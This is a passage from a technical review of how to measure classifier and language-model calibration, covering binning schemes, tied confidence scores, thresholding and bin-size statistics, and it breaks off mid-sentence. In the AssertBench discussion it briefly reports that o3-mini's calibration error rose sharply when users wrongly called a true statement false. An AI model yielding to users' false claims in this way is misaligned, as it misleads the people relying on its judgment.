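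Fixed-width bins also keep the sparse middle visible as a separate part of the diagram. Nguyen and O'Connor defend equal-mass bins by pointing out that the spacing of the points gives the same information. Points crowd into the bottom-left and top-right corners when the model separates true and false cases well, and a large gap between neighboring points means that the details of the curve there are unknown. Readers have to know to look for these gaps, and drawing each bin's width as a horizontal bar would make them harder to miss.

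Either scheme can hide errors when a bin contains both overestimates and underestimates. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon et al., 2019) gives an extreme example with 1,000 predictions. The model gives 450 answers a confidence of 0.52, and all are wrong. It gives the other 550 a confidence of 0.58, and all are right. All 1,000 fall in the fixed-width bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where the average confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is only 0.003. Ten equal-mass bins would give an ECE of 0.42, because most of them would contain only wrong answers or only right ones.

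Equal-mass bins are more prone to this problem where predictions are sparse. With five bins of 2,000 predictions each, the fourth would combine the underestimated scores between 0.02 and 0.1 with the overestimated ones above 0.1. The ECE of the constructed data would fall from 0.016 to 0.014, although the model had not changed.

### Adaptive calibration error

Nixon and colleagues turned equal-mass binning into a measure for models with many classes, which they called adaptive calibration error (ACE). For K classes and R bins per class, it is

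ACE = (1/KR) Σₖ Σᵣ |acc(r, k) − conf(r, k)|

Here conf(r, k) is the average score in bin r for class k, and acc(r, k) is the fraction of those predictions where k was the right class. The formula has no weights because all the bins hold the same number of predictions. With a single event, K is 1 and the ACE equals the ECE over equal-mass bins. With many classes, most of each class's scores are tiny, so a large share of the bins contain only scores very close to 0.

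Nixon and colleagues then tested how much the number of bins affects conclusions. Researchers often use calibration error to rank recalibration methods, which adjust a model's scores after training, so a good measure should rank them similarly whatever the number of bins. They ranked such methods for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. They then computed the rank correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.59 for measures with equal-mass bins and 0.37 for measures with fixed-width bins.

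They recommended equal-mass bins based on this evidence. But 0.59 is well below 1, so the number of bins still affected the ranking. Scoring every class instead of only the top answer made about as much difference, with an average of 0.60 for every class and 0.36 for the top answer.

A second experiment favored fixed-width bins. Nixon and colleagues tested how closely different calibration measures agreed on which of ten models with the same architecture was best calibrated. The table gives the average rank correlations for each kind of measure.

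| Image set | Fixed-width measures | Equal-mass measures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| MNIST | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The measures with equal-mass bins agreed less on all three sets. Neither experiment could show which scheme came closer to the true calibration error, because the true error was unknown and a stable measure can still be wrong.

In their CIFAR-10 results, temperature scaling, which softens or sharpens all of a model's scores with one constant, ranked first of eight recalibration methods under the ordinary ECE. When they switched to equal-mass bins and changed nothing else, it ranked fifth. One probable reason is that the differences between methods were small. The classifier's ECE was only 0.024 before any recalibration and 0.007 after one of the methods.

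In *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors*, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2021) trained 540 simple classifiers on artificial data and computed each one's calibration error from about two million predictions. They then tested how well each binning scheme recovered that value from samples of 30 to 500 predictions. For the confidence in the top answer, equal-mass bins did worse than the alternatives when used on their own, which they attributed to extra variance. When they scored each class separately, so that most scores were very close to 0 or 1, no method was always the most accurate. The most accurate in small samples was a version of equal-mass binning that lets each prediction count partly toward two neighboring bins. These samples were far smaller than 10,000, so the results are weak evidence about larger test sets.

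### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers report results under both schemes for the same predictions. The most detailed is by Kong and colleagues, who recalibrate language models without using any correct answers. A model trained to follow instructions tends to be overconfident, so they adjust its confidence using the better-calibrated model from before that training. The table shows the ECE on MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

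| Model | 10 fixed-width bins | 15 fixed-width bins | 10 equal-mass bins | 15 equal-mass bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-8B, recalibrated | 0.035 | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.071 |
| Ministral-3-8B, original | 0.166 | 0.166 | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Ministral-3-8B, recalibrated | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.045 |

The original models have the same ECE under every binning scheme. This happens when a model is overconfident in every bin, because the gaps all have the same sign and the ECE equals the average confidence minus the accuracy. The original Qwen model answered 82.5 per cent of the questions correctly, so its average confidence must have been about 95 per cent.

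After recalibration, the Qwen model's ECE is about twice as high with ten equal-mass bins as with ten fixed-width bins. The recalibrated confidences are probably too high for some scores and too low for others, and these errors cancel within wide bins. Recalibration lowered the ECE under every binning scheme, but the reduction was 73 per cent with fixed-width bins and 45 per cent with equal-mass bins.

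The choice of bins can also change which method appears better calibrated. On CommonsenseQA, another set of multiple-choice questions, a rival method for Qwen3-8B had a lower calibration error than Kong and colleagues' method with ten fixed-width bins (0.0631 against 0.0638), but a higher one with ten equal-mass bins (0.0716 against 0.0708). Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.02, so neither result can be used to rank the methods.

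Other papers also show that the choice of bins barely affects large calibration errors but can change small ones a good deal. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports an error of 0.143 for a model's published confidences with ten fixed-width bins and 0.141 with ten equal-mass bins. After temperature scaling, the error was 0.073 with fixed-width bins and 0.091 with equal-mass bins. After isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls, the error was 0.108 and 0.105, respectively. Temperature scaling had the lower error under both schemes, but its lead shrank from 0.035 with fixed-width bins to 0.014 with equal-mass bins.

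In *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on two networks that detect an irregular heartbeat from wrist sensors. On the smaller network, the worst-calibrated method scored 0.122 with both fixed-width and adaptive bins, while the best scored 0.048 with fixed-width bins and 0.057 with adaptive ones. Bench and colleagues saw no noteworthy change in the ranking of methods between the two binning schemes.

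The largest comparison covers 1,248 results for patient groups in clinical risk models. *KAISEN* (2026) computed the ECE for each result with ten fixed-width bins and again with ten equal-mass bins, and found a rank correlation of 0.96 between the two sets of values. The average ECE was 0.069 with fixed-width bins and 0.076 with equal-mass bins. Switching the type of bin typically changed the ECE by only 0.01, but it changed one result by 0.069, as much as the average ECE with fixed-width bins.

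These papers suggest that one binning scheme is enough to show that a model is badly calibrated, but showing that a model is well calibrated, or that one good method beats another, requires both fixed-width and equal-mass bins.

### Hybrid bins

Nixon and colleagues acknowledge that equal-mass bins can become far too wide where predictions are sparse. They consider using a very large number of bins as one remedy, but note that this makes every estimate noisier and the result harder to read. In the constructed data, bins of 100 predictions would restore the eight bins between 0.1 and 0.9, but would also split the 6,000 lowest predictions into 60 bins with an average of one true case each.

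Limiting bin width addresses only the sparse region. Bins are filled from the lowest score up, and each closes as soon as it holds β predictions or the next score would make it wider than a set limit. With β = 1,000 and a limit of 0.2, the seven bins below 0.1 stay as they were. The predictions between 0.1 and 0.9 fall into four bins of about 200, with gaps of 0.05, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.15, so the large gap is visible again. Those above 0.9 fall into two bins of 1,000 and 1,200. The four middle bins are less precise than the rest, so the diagram should show their counts.

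Another hybrid keeps fixed edges but spaces them evenly on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a score q is ln(q/(1 − q)), which is 0 at q = 0.5, 2.2 at 0.9, 4.6 at 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999. Bins of equal width on this scale are wide in the middle of the probability scale and narrow near 0 and 1. The six groups in the constructed data are already close to such bins, because their edges of 0.02, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.98 have log-odds of −3.9, −2.2, 0, 2.2 and 3.9.

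Log-odds bin edges are the same for every model, and they separate a score of 0.99 from one of 0.999, which matters when an error has serious consequences. The bins still hold unequal counts, with the six groups ranging from 400 predictions to 6,000. The two end bins have to be open-ended because scores of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite log-odds.

The log-odds scale is also useful for plotting equal-mass bins. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) warns that bin edges can almost coincide when a classifier's scores are very close to 0 and 1. Six of the ten equal-mass bins in the constructed data lie below 0.02, so their points would overlap on an ordinary diagram. Using log-odds on both axes would spread them out, but a bin with no true cases, or only true cases, could not be plotted without some adjustment.

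Posocco and Bonnefoy leave the bin edges in place but split each prediction between the two bins whose centers are nearest, in proportion to how close it is to each. With ten fixed-width bins, a score of 0.68 counts 70 per cent toward the bin centered on 0.65 and 30 per cent toward the one centered on 0.75. A small change in a score therefore changes the result only slightly, whereas with ordinary bins a score that crosses an edge moves entirely into the next bin.

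Other schemes use the labels to choose the bins. *h-calibration* (2025) describes sweep binning, which uses the largest number of bins for which the observed frequency still rises from each bin to the next. It also mentions I-Max binning, which is meant to preserve the information the scores carry about the labels. The paper leaves I-Max out of its evaluation because the method was designed to recalibrate models, not to check their calibration.

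When most scores lie near 0 or 1, equal-mass bins with a width limit are a sensible default for the diagram. Bin edges set on the log-odds scale are better for comparing several models at the same scores.

### One name for several measures

The abbreviation ACE can mean either adaptive or average calibration error. In Marinho's R package, released in July 2026, the function `ace()` computes the *average* calibration error. It uses fixed-width bins and gives every non-empty bin the same weight, however few predictions it holds. According to the manual, the function does not build adaptive bins.

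In the constructed data, the absolute gaps in the ten fixed-width bins add up to 0.825, so this function would return their mean, about 0.083. Nixon and colleagues' ACE, applied to the single event with ten equal-mass bins, is 0.016. The fixed-width result is about five times as large because the eight middle bins hold 8 per cent of the predictions but have 80 per cent of the weight in the unweighted average.

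Research papers also use the term ACE inconsistently. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) uses it for an unweighted average over non-empty bins and notes that more bins can increase the influence of sparse regions. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) uses ACE in Nixon and colleagues' sense and calls the unweighted average the "reliability-diagram score".

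The ECE over equal-mass bins has several names. *Socrates Loss* calls it AdaECE, *h-calibration* marks it with "em" for equal mass, and *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) uses AECE for its adaptive version. The "size" of a bin can mean the number of predictions it holds, as in Nguyen and O'Connor's "fixed-size bins", or its width, as in Posocco and Bonnefoy's "bins of equal size".

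Two measures in the same paper may differ in more than their bins. When Bench and colleagues split their results by true diagnosis, one method had an ECE of 0.026 and an ACE of 0.180 on recordings with a normal heartbeat. Moving the bin edges is unlikely to make an error seven times larger, so the two measures may have been calculated for different events, such as "the top answer is right" and "the heartbeat is irregular". Before comparing a published ACE with another figure, a reader should check which event it was calculated for, how the bins are drawn and whether the average is weighted.

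## Repeated scores and vanishingly small scores

Equal-mass binning can go wrong when many predictions have the same score, because their order in the sorted list is arbitrary. It can also go wrong when a model scores many classes at once, because scores close to zero fill most of the bins.

### What ties do to the calibration error

Suppose a language model answers 300 questions, states a confidence of 0.95 every time, and gets 270 right. Its accuracy is 0.90, so the gap is 0.05. If we split the list into three bins of 100 and all 30 wrong answers fall in the first bin, the bins have accuracies of 0.70, 1.00 and 1.00, and gaps of 0.25, −0.05 and −0.05. The ECE, which is the average absolute gap, rises from 0.05 to 0.117, and the RMS error rises from 0.05 to 0.15.

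This order can easily arise by accident. When Python's standard function sorts (score, label) pairs, it orders those with equal scores by label, so wrong answers (0) come before right ones (1).

The damage can be even greater for a well-calibrated model. The table compares the 300 answers with another 300 that have the same accuracy but are perfectly calibrated, with a stated confidence of 0.90.

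| Treatment of the tied answers | ECE if all state 0.95 | ECE if all state 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| One bin | 0.050 | 0 |
| Three bins, wrong answers first | 0.117 | 0.133 |
| Three bins, random order, average of many shuffles | 0.050 | 0.020 |

The measured error can also be too small when tied scores are split between bins that contain other scores. In one example, 50 answers score 0.90 and all are right, 100 score 0.95 and 85 are right, and 50 score 1.00 and 45 are right. With a separate bin for each score, the ECE is 0.10. With two bins of 100 answers, the ECE is 0.05 if the wrong answers at 0.95 are sorted before the right ones and 0.125 if they are sorted after them.

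### Where ties come from

Tied scores come mainly from language models that state their confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, math and common misconceptions, and asked them to state their confidence after each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100.

| Model | Most common value | Share of answers | Share of the three most common values | Different values used |
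|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 |

If Gemini's answers were sorted into ten equal-mass bins, six bins would contain only answers with a confidence of 100. Only 79 per cent of those answers were right, so the measured error could change a great deal depending on how the tied answers were ordered.

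Frequencies over repeated samples also produce ties. The parser scores that Keith and colleagues took from 100 sampled parses can have only 101 values. Matta and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question and used the share that agreed as the confidence, which allows at most 17 values when all 16 answers are usable. But these values covered the whole scale, while the same model's stated confidences were nearly all close to 0 or 1. On 1,500 factual questions, the RMS error was 0.25 for the sampled frequencies and 0.78 for the stated confidences. However, Han and colleagues reported that sampling takes 100 times the computation, which they considered prohibitive for hard reasoning questions.

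Rounding can create ties even among a classifier's ordinary probabilities. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in language models, has no value between about 0.996 and 1. If we stored the constructed data in this format, the 1,500 predictions above 0.98 would have at most six different scores. Computing and saving the probabilities in a more precise format avoids this.

### Three remedies

The simplest change to equal-mass binning is to keep tied scores together. After a bin reaches its target size β, the analyst keeps adding predictions until the score changes, then starts the next bin. This can still mix a very common score with others. If 60 answers at 0.90 precede 300 at 0.95 and β is 100, the first bin would contain all 360. To prevent this, the analyst can close the current bin whenever the next score has at least β predictions of its own. The bins will differ in size, so the ECE and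 RMS formulas must keep their bin weights.

If there are only a few different scores, each can have its own bin. The gap in each bin is then the difference between that score and its local precision, so errors at different scores can't cancel out. This suits the 15 to 28 values in Dai and Wang's study, although the rare values need to be merged with their neighbors. Matta and colleagues' 20 fixed-width bins also put each possible sampled frequency in its own bin, because the possible values are 0.0625 apart and each bin is only 0.05 wide.

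The third remedy is to shuffle the tied predictions, compute the error, and average the results over many shuffles. Adding a tiny random amount to each score does much the same. PyHealth, a library for health-care models, does this in its code for histogram binning, a recalibration method. Shuffling makes the result independent of the order in the file, but splitting a tied group still adds noise. In the example at 0.90, the average error settles at 0.02 instead of 0, however many times we shuffle. Keeping ties together is therefore better unless the software requires bins of equal size.

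Fixed-width bins never split tied scores, but they make the rule for scores on a bin edge matter more. With 20 bins, for example, 0.90 and 0.95 both lie on an edge.

### How the bins and the confidence scale change the result

Dai and Wang calculated GPT-5.2's ECE on the MMLU exam questions with different numbers of fixed-width bins. It was 0.082 with 10 bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. They report a change of up to about 13 per cent between 10 and 20 bins, but the increase from 0.082 to 0.102 is 24 per cent. An increase is expected because going from 10 to 20 bins cuts every bin in half, and splitting a bin can never lower the ECE.

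They also compared ten fixed-width bins with ten equal-mass bins and repeated the comparison after asking for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20.

| Model | Confidence scale | ECE, fixed-width | ECE, equal-mass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.051 | 0.031 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–20 | 0.054 | 0.048 | 0.006 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.078 | 0.037 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.007 |

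Dai and Wang conclude that the choice of bins can dominate the ECE when confidences are concentrated on a few values. They describe their equal-mass bins without giving a rule for ties, so the order of tied answers may have affected the equal-mass figures. The exact values are also somewhat uncertain, because two of their tables give different figures (0.054 and 0.051) for GPT-5.2 with ten fixed-width bins on the 0–20 scale.

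The shorter scale appears to improve calibration, but how much depends on the bins. GPT-5.2's ECE fell by 34 per cent with fixed-width bins but only 6 per cent with equal-mass bins, and LLaMA-4-Maverick's fell by 29 and 4 per cent. Dai and Wang also measured how well the confidences separated right answers from wrong ones, relative to the model's ability at the task. This improved for every model, which is better evidence for the shorter scale because the measure doesn't use calibration bins.

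Other changes to the scale did not help. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models still gave confidences near the top, and these separated right answers from wrong ones less well. On a scale from 0 to 73, about 77 per cent of GPT-5.2's confidences were still multiples of five, compared with 94 per cent on the usual scale. On a scale from 3 to 38, some models gave numbers outside the range, in up to 21 per cent of answers.

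The wording of the request also affects stated confidences. Han and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 to explain its confidence score on simple math problems. o3 gave no explanation, but it stopped giving scores below 50, and its RMS error fell from 24 to 9 per cent with no change in accuracy. A calibration result for stated confidences should therefore include the prompt, the scale and a count of each value.

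### Binning in AssertBench and Humanity's Last Exam

Benchmark papers often describe their binning only briefly, so how they treat ties may be clear only from the code. *AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025), which tests whether language models hold to their judgment of a true statement when the user says it is false, includes its binning code in full. The code sorts the stated confidences, cuts the list after every 50 and adds any remainder to the last bin. It has no rule for ties, and it uses NumPy's default sort, which does not guarantee any particular order among equal values.

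If that order is unrelated to which answers are right, it does limited harm. A perfectly calibrated group of answers tied at 0.90 would have an RMS error of about 0.04 in bins of 50. AssertBench's main differences are much larger. For o3-mini, the error was about 68 percentage points higher when the user wrongly called the statement false than when the user correctly called it true.

The binning in Humanity's Last Exam is harder to establish. Matta and colleagues cite the benchmark for an RMS error over 20 equal-width bins, but its own paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), doesn't specify any bins where it explains the calibration error. It refers to the implementation in *PixMix* (2021), a paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues on training image classifiers. According to the benchmark's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, that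 implementation runs with its default settings.

Those defaults are probably equal-mass bins of 100 scores each. Nixon and colleagues mention that Hendrycks and colleagues used adaptive bins in 2018. A function in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*, which links to one of Hendrycks's code repositories as its source, sorts the scores and puts 100 in each bin by default.

The loop in the pytorch-ood function stops one bin early, so the function ignores the most confident predictions. At the default setting, it leaves out between 100 and 199 predictions, because the last bin includes any remainder. A test set with only 100 to 199 predictions therefore has just one bin, and the function returns a calibration error of 0 whatever the scores are.

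Published results suggest that the calibration errors for Humanity's Last Exam have the same flaw. If every answer counts, the RMS error can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. Han and colleagues report 93 per cent average confidence and 8 per cent accuracy for OpenAI's o1, so the error should be at least 85 per cent, but they report 83. Leaving out 100 of the 2,500 answers, all with 100 per cent confidence, would lower the error from 85 to about 83.

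That discrepancy could have another cause, such as unanswered questions that count as wrong in the accuracy but not in the calibration error. A second result is harder to explain in this way. Han and colleagues replaced the stated confidences with random numbers spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. With an accuracy of a, the RMS error over all answers should then be about

√( 1/12 + (1/2 − a)² )

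For o1 this is 0.51, but the reported value is 0.45. Leaving out the top 100 to 199 of the 2,500 answers (4 to 8 per cent) would give between 0.44 and 0.48. Unanswered questions could account for the difference only if nearly half the answers were missing.

Han and colleagues report an error of 4 per cent for o1 on the simple math problems, which does not fit with skipping the top fixed-width bin. The model stated 100 per cent nearly every time, so almost all its answers would be skipped and its error would be close to 0.

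An omission of this size would not change the finding that o1 was badly overconfident. It could matter more in a small test set, or for someone who acts only on the most confident answers. It also makes ties a bigger problem. If more answers have a stated confidence of 100 per cent than fit in one bin, which of them are left out of the calculation depends on their arbitrary order.

### When nearly all scores are close to zero

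When we treat each of many classes as a separate event and use equal-mass bins, the many tiny scores can bury a serious error.

Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes labels 50,000 images. For the class "fox", it gives 50 images a score of 0.9, and 35 of them show foxes. All other images have a "fox" score of practically zero, and none shows a fox. The 0.9 scores are therefore too high by 0.20. But if we divide the images into ten equal-mass bins by score, each bin holds 5,000 images, so the 50 high scores share the top bin with 4,950 scores near zero. We would expect 45 foxes in that bin and there are 35, a gap of 10/5,000 = 0.002. The other nine gaps are practically zero, so the average gap for the class is 0.0002.

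Nixon and colleagues propose thresholding, which leaves out every score below a small cut-off such as 0.01 or 0.001. Adding this step to their adaptive calibration error gives the thresholded adaptive calibration error (TACE), which forms bins from the remaining scores for each class. With a cut-off of 0.01, only the 50 high scores for "fox" remain, and the average gap is at least 0.20.

Thresholding keeps more information than evaluating only the top answer. A second choice can score nearly 0.5, and Nixon and colleagues point out that a physician may care about the second or third most likely disease.

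Even a low cut-off can remove most of the data. The scores for one image add up to 1, so fewer than 100 of them can exceed 0.01. With 1,000 classes, a cut-off of 0.01 therefore removes at least 90 per cent of the scores. The gaps at the remaining scores are still valid, because each gap uses only predictions with the same score and the cut-off doesn't select by label. But the average now covers a different set of predictions, as the constructed data show.

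| Cut-off | Predictions left out | True cases left out | ECE of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 0.02 | 6,000 | 60 | 0.033 |
| 0.1 | 7,000 | 120 | 0.041 |

A cut-off of 0.02 doubles the ECE, although the model is the same. The cut-off also hides the doubled event rate among the lowest scores. That error may matter most when the model predicts a rare disease or a dangerous failure.

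The same cut-off can also remove different numbers of predictions from two models. A model with more extreme scores will usually have more of them below 0.01, so the two models' TACE values may be based on different cases.

In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020) used TACE to rank ensembles, which are groups of networks that make predictions together. The ranking changed with the cut-off and the number of bins, so comparing two models' TACE values at a single choice of these settings can't establish which model is better calibrated.

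Thresholding didn't consistently help in Nixon and colleagues' own results either. They tested how similarly calibration measures ranked ten models. On CIFAR-10, the average rank correlation was 0.50 for measures with a cut-off and 0.58 for those without. The correlation was slightly higher with a cut-off than without on Fashion-MNIST (0.20 versus 0.17) and MNIST (0.13 versus 0.11).

An analyst who uses a cut-off should repeat the calculation with several cut-offs and numbers of bins, and report how many predictions each cut-off removes. The removed predictions can go in their own bin, shown with the expected and actual numbers of true cases.

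## How many predictions to put in a bin

The bins described so far ranged from 50 predictions in AssertBench to 5,000 in Nguyen and O'Connor's experiments. A larger bin gives a steadier estimate of the true frequency, but it covers a wider range of scores and can hide errors within that range.

### The noise in one bin

Take a bin of β predictions whose events happen independently, each with probability p. A label is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). Variances of independent labels add up, so the number of true cases has variance βp(1 − p). Dividing the count by β to get the observed frequency divides the variance by β², which leaves p(1 − p)/β. The standard error is the square root:

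SE = √(p(1 − p)/β)

With enough true and false cases in the bin, the observed frequency lies within two standard errors of p about 95 per cent of the time.

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, so the standard error for a bin of β predictions is at most 0.5/√β. Nguyen and O'Connor use this upper bound to justify bins of equal size. The table compares this bound with the standard error for a rare event.

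| β | Ceiling, 0.5/√β | SE when p = 0.01 | SE as a share of p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 99% |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.007 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 31% |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 14% |

Halving the noise takes four times as many predictions.

The probabilities in a real bin differ from one another, which makes the formula slightly too conservative. Dependence between the labels is a bigger problem. If a model answers ten questions about each document and tends to get them all right or all wrong, 1,000 answers carry little more information than 100 independent ones.

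### Why the ceiling is not enough near 0 and 1

With 1,000 predictions in a bin, the standard error is at most 0.016. That is precise enough for a frequency of 0.5 but useless for telling 0.001 from 0.002. For rare events, the relative error matters more:

SE/p = √((1 − p)/(βp)) ≈ 1/√(βp)

A bin of β predictions with event probability p should contain about βp events, and the precision of the observed rate depends on that number. Four events give a relative error of 50 per cent, 25 give 20 per cent, and 100 give 10 per cent. If the event happens once in 1,000 cases, the bin needs 4,000, 25,000 or 100,000 predictions to reach those counts. The same arithmetic applies to probabilities near 1, with non-events in place of events.

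The 6,000 lowest predictions in the constructed data include 60 true cases, so their frequency of 1 per cent has a relative error of 13 per cent. That error is small enough to show that the predicted 0.5 per cent is too low. Splitting these predictions into six bins of 1,000 leaves ten true cases in each and raises the relative error to 32 per cent.

Nguyen and O'Connor used at least 200 predictions per bin so that they could treat the observed frequency as normally distributed. This approximation works in the middle of the scale, but 200 predictions with a true rate of 1 per cent contain only two events on average. With two events, the usual 95 per cent interval would run from −0.4 to 2.4 per cent. In 13 per cent of such bins, no events would occur and the estimated standard error would be zero, as if the rate were known exactly.

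A bin with no events still gives an upper limit on the event rate p. The chance of seeing no events in β cases is (1 − p)^β, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/β, so the 95 per cent upper limit is about 3/β. The limit rises to about 4.7/β with one event and 6.3/β with two.

If all β predictions in a bin are correct, we can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the model is right at least 1 − 3/β of the time. To show that it is right at least 99.9 per cent of the time, we therefore need 3,000 predictions without an error. A model that is right exactly 99.9 per cent of the time has only a 5 per cent chance of making no errors in 3,000 predictions, and one that is right 99.99 per cent of the time has a 74 per cent chance. The 1,500 constructed predictions above 0.98 could show a reliability of at most 99.8 per cent, even if all of them were correct.

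Refuting a claim of 99.9 per cent accuracy also takes more than one or two errors in 1,000 predictions. If the claim is true, we expect one error, and three or more occur by chance 8 per cent of the time.

### What a wide bin hides

Putting all the data in one bin would minimize sampling noise, but it could hide miscalibration because overestimates and underestimates cancel within a bin. Apart from sampling noise, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it.

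*Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) gives an extreme example of errors cancelling within bins. It concerns forecasts of a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, which are calibrated if outcomes fall evenly across the forecast's percentiles. The forecasts are wrong in a pattern that repeats 50 times across the percentile scale, and their true calibration error is 0.127. With ten equal bins, each bin would contain five complete cycles, so the measured error would be zero. With 100 bins it would still be zero, because each bin would contain half a cycle, in which the errors in the two directions are equally large. With 200 bins, no bin would mix the two directions, and the measured error would be the full 0.127.

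More bins also add noise. Kipnis calculates that with 5,000 outcomes, a test can use at most 303 bins if its false-alarm and missed-error rates are to total no more than 0.1. This maximum depends on the fourth power of the error to be detected, so it drops to 18 for an error half as large. The formula does not apply directly to yes/no predictions.

In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) construct a similar case for yes/no predictions. The true frequency alternates between 0.2 above and 0.2 below the score over 25 cycles, so the true RMS error is 0.2. Ten bins can detect at most 40 per cent of the squared error, so the measured RMS error is at most 0.13.

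Real models seldom behave like this. Chatterjee and Barber expect the error of ordinary classifiers to vary smoothly with the score. Nguyen and O'Connor tested two simple classifiers on tweets, and both gave scores that were too low at the bottom of the scale and too high at the top. When the error changes sign only once, cancellation affects only the bin where the change happens. In the constructed data, the error changes sign once, at 0.1.

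A wide bin can also understate a gap without any cancellation, by averaging it with smaller ones. The eighth of the ten equal-mass bins reduced the gap of 0.15 to 0.09 in this way.

### Bias against variance

Suppose we use a bin's observed frequency to estimate the local precision at a score q, written L(q). The expected squared error has two parts:

(average of L over the bin − L(q))² + p(1 − p)/β

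The mean squared error of a bin's estimate is the sum of its squared bias, which tends to grow as the bin gets wider, and its variance, which shrinks as β, the number of predictions in the bin, grows. Nguyen and O'Connor called how to choose the bin size fairly a major unsolved issue, since large bins make a model look better calibrated than it is and small bins make it look worse.

A simple case shows how the best size changes with the amount of data. Divide N evenly spread predictions into B equal bins, and let the calibration curve have a constant slope. Each bin is 1/B wide, so the squared bias is proportional to 1/B². Each bin holds N/B predictions, so the variance is proportional to B/N. With constants a and c, the total is

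a/B² + cB/N

which is smallest at B = (2aN/c)^(1/3). The number of bins should grow as the cube root of the sample. Eight times as much data calls for twice as many bins, each holding four times as many predictions.

Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, prove an upper bound of this form for equal-mass bins. Their aim is to recalibrate a model by replacing each score with the observed frequency in its bin. They make three assumptions:

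1. The scores have a continuous distribution, so there are no ties.
2. The true frequency never falls as the score rises.
3. The true frequency changes little where there are few predictions. Between any two scores, it rises by at most K times the share of predictions that lie between them.

When scores crowd near 0 and 1, the third assumption holds only with a large K. In the constructed data, the true frequency rises by about 0.7 between scores of 0.1 and 0.9, but only 8 per cent of the predictions lie in that range, so K is nearly 9. For a calibrated model with evenly spread scores, K is 1. The best number of bins under the bound grows as K^(2/3), so the constructed data would need about four times as many bins as evenly spread scores. Without the third assumption, the bias part of the bound falls only as 1/B, and balancing it against the noise gives a number of bins proportional to the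 square root of N.

Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, reach the cube-root rule for measuring calibration instead of correcting it. Their result covers both fixed-width and equal-mass bins for yes/no predictions. It assumes that there are no ties and that the slope of the calibration curve has a limit, L. For fixed-width bins, the expected difference between the measured ECE and the true calibration error is at most

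(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2/N)

This guarantee is too loose to determine how many bins to use for 10,000 predictions. With L = 1, the slope of the diagonal, the bound is 0.15 for 22 bins and reaches its minimum of 0.12 at about 49 bins. Both figures are several times the ECE of the constructed data, 0.016. The theorem shows how the number of bins should grow with the sample size, but using exactly N^(1/3) bins also assumes that the constant in front is 1.

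The exact number of bins often matters little. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, the error changed only slowly around the best number. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, advises against searching for an optimal number for a calibration plot. It recommends keeping the counts roughly equal and avoiding empty bins where possible, and plotting the distribution of confidences above the diagram.

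### Rules for choosing

The simplest rule is to put the same number of predictions, β, in every bin. Nguyen and O'Connor used 5,000, which suited their large test sets. Their 100,000 test tweets filled 20 bins, each with a standard error of at most 0.007. The two classifiers had RMS calibration errors of 0.105 and 0.041, and noise of that size was too small to explain the difference.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* uses the Sturges rule, a traditional formula for histograms:

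B = ⌈log₂ N + 1⌉, with a minimum of 5

The brackets mean rounding up. The rule gives 11 bins for the study's 1,000 questions, but only 21 for a million. Extra data therefore mostly adds predictions to each bin rather than adding bins, and a bend in the curve can stay hidden however much data there is. The study's three versions of a language model kept the same order by ECE with 15 or 32 bins. This is weak support for the rule, because the ECEs differed by at most 0.006 and each had a 95 per cent interval about 0.05 wide.

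A third approach starts from the error that the analyst is willing to accept. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, prove a guarantee that covers all the equal-mass bins at once. With probability 1 − δ, every observed frequency is within
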